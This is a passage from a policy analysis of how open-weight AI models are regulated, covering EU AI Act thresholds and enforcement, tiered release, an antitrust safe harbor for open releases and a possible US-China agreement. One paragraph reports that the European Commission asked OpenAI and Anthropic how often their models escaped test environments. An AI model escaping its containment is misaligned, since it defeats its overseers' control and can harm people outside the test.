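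The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law and China's draft export rules. By the rough estimates in the previous section, which assume 30 trillion training tokens, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and MiniMax's M4 are all above the EU threshold. Amazon's Ergo is just below it at 9.9 × 10^24, and a little more training data would put it over. The EU's rule could therefore cover several Chinese models that would fall below China's draft threshold.

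The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office expects developers to have appointed a representative where the law requires one. A lab with no office or revenue in Europe could still ignore the law, and Europeans could download its model from a server outside Europe.

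Some duties also suit open models badly, because a developer can't monitor copies on other people's machines. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers acknowledges this. It encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that will use the model.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). For a start-up with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is therefore €15 million.

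A European Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could carry out such an order for a closed model within hours. For an open model, the Commission could try to get websites and hosting providers to stop offering it in the EU, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

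In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies she did not name. The safety questions covered outside testing and how developers monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

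On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their models had escaped from test environments and which incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the Commission could open investigations next.

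Whether the Act covers such incidents is disputed. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale, although a Commission official argued that it could apply if an escaped model affected the EU market. When that article appeared, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November campaigners were still urging the Commission to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims about things like computing power, because the strictest duties rely on what companies say about themselves.

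Checking those claims would take more people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), fewer than four for each of the roughly ten companies that received safety questions.

### Letting measured risk decide

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release as an alternative to opening or closing all models. A developer would show through testing how dangerous a model is, then release it as widely as the results justify. A harmless model could be fully open, while a lab might offer a more dangerous one only to vetted researchers or through a monitored service. This would avoid burdening small models that add no danger, and it would give labs a reason to develop safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published.

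Tests can't prove a model safe. Zhang notes that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could release that model anyway and watch how people used it. A lab that publishes weights can't take them back, yet it must decide on equally uncertain evidence. If it must prove safety first, it may never publish a strong model, and if it only has to find no clear danger, it will sometimes publish a dangerous one.

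Voluntary tiers also fail if one capable lab ignores them. A law could bind every lab in a country, and members of Congress have repeatedly proposed allowing open release only for low-risk frontier models. AI Frontiers objects that such bills would make it a crime to upload, or even download, some open models. The bills would also leave foreign labs free to publish their weights.

### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

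American labs want to cooperate against security threats, including the distillation of their models, but antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. They have asked Congress for a "safe harbor" from antitrust lawsuits. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it on the condition that any lab using it publishes capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

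The exchange would give labs a reason to publish that doesn't depend on selling chips or cloud services. Developers could plan around the next American model, which they can't do while releases are occasional and voluntary. Independent evaluation would also come before the weights were public, when it can still prevent harm.

The think tank concedes that each model would have to be strong enough to beat its Chinese rivals, safe enough to publish and of little use to competitors trying to copy the lab's methods. It thinks a narrow range of models meets these conditions. That range could disappear if the best Chinese open model is already good at hacking, because an American model that beats it may fail the risk evaluation, and one that passes may attract few users. A lab could also decline the protection and publish nothing, and the proposal would not affect Chinese labs.

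Hedlin instead suggests that the US government promise labs tens of billions of dollars for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. This might attract start-ups that would gain little from antitrust protection, but it wouldn't restrain a lab that didn't want the money.

### An agreement between the United States and China

Most of the strongest open models come from the United States and China, so an agreement between the two could cover most of the problem. According to The Wire China, American media reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups was on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in the spring of 2026. The article calls open weights unusually suitable for cooperation. Both governments want open models to thrive, and a disaster involving one could turn the public in both countries against them. Researchers anywhere can also inspect a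 published model, so neither government would have to take the other's word.

That last advantage is limited because outsiders can inspect the weights only after publication, when they could prove that a lab had broken the agreement but couldn't undo the release. To prevent a prohibited release, each country would have to let the other see tests of unpublished models, which requires the trust that open weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

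Hedlin argues that the United States needs frontier open models of its own before it can negotiate limits with China. Otherwise, China could see the proposed limits as an attempt to damage its industry. Meta and Amazon have each released a very large open model since he wrote this in September, so the two countries' positions are now more alike. He also suggests sharing methods for making open models safer, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This might be easier to agree on than limits, since neither country would have to give anything up.

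The two governments have also been moving separately towards control. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (July 2026), MacCarthy described American export orders as effectively a licensing system and expected China to require its most capable models to be closed. China's October draft was milder, promising automatic licences for most open releases. China's standards body has also begun drafting rules for how labs release open models and how others reuse them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. These standards could give negotiators something specific to compare. Neither government has publicly proposed a shared limit on which weights labs may publish.

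Even if the United States and China agreed on a limit for open releases, a lab in a third country, such as France's Mistral, could publish a model that exceeded it. That would end the delay in open release, but the delay might still have been useful. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, had a wide lead over other open models, so if Moonshot alone had held it back, defenders would have had until another lab caught up to prepare.
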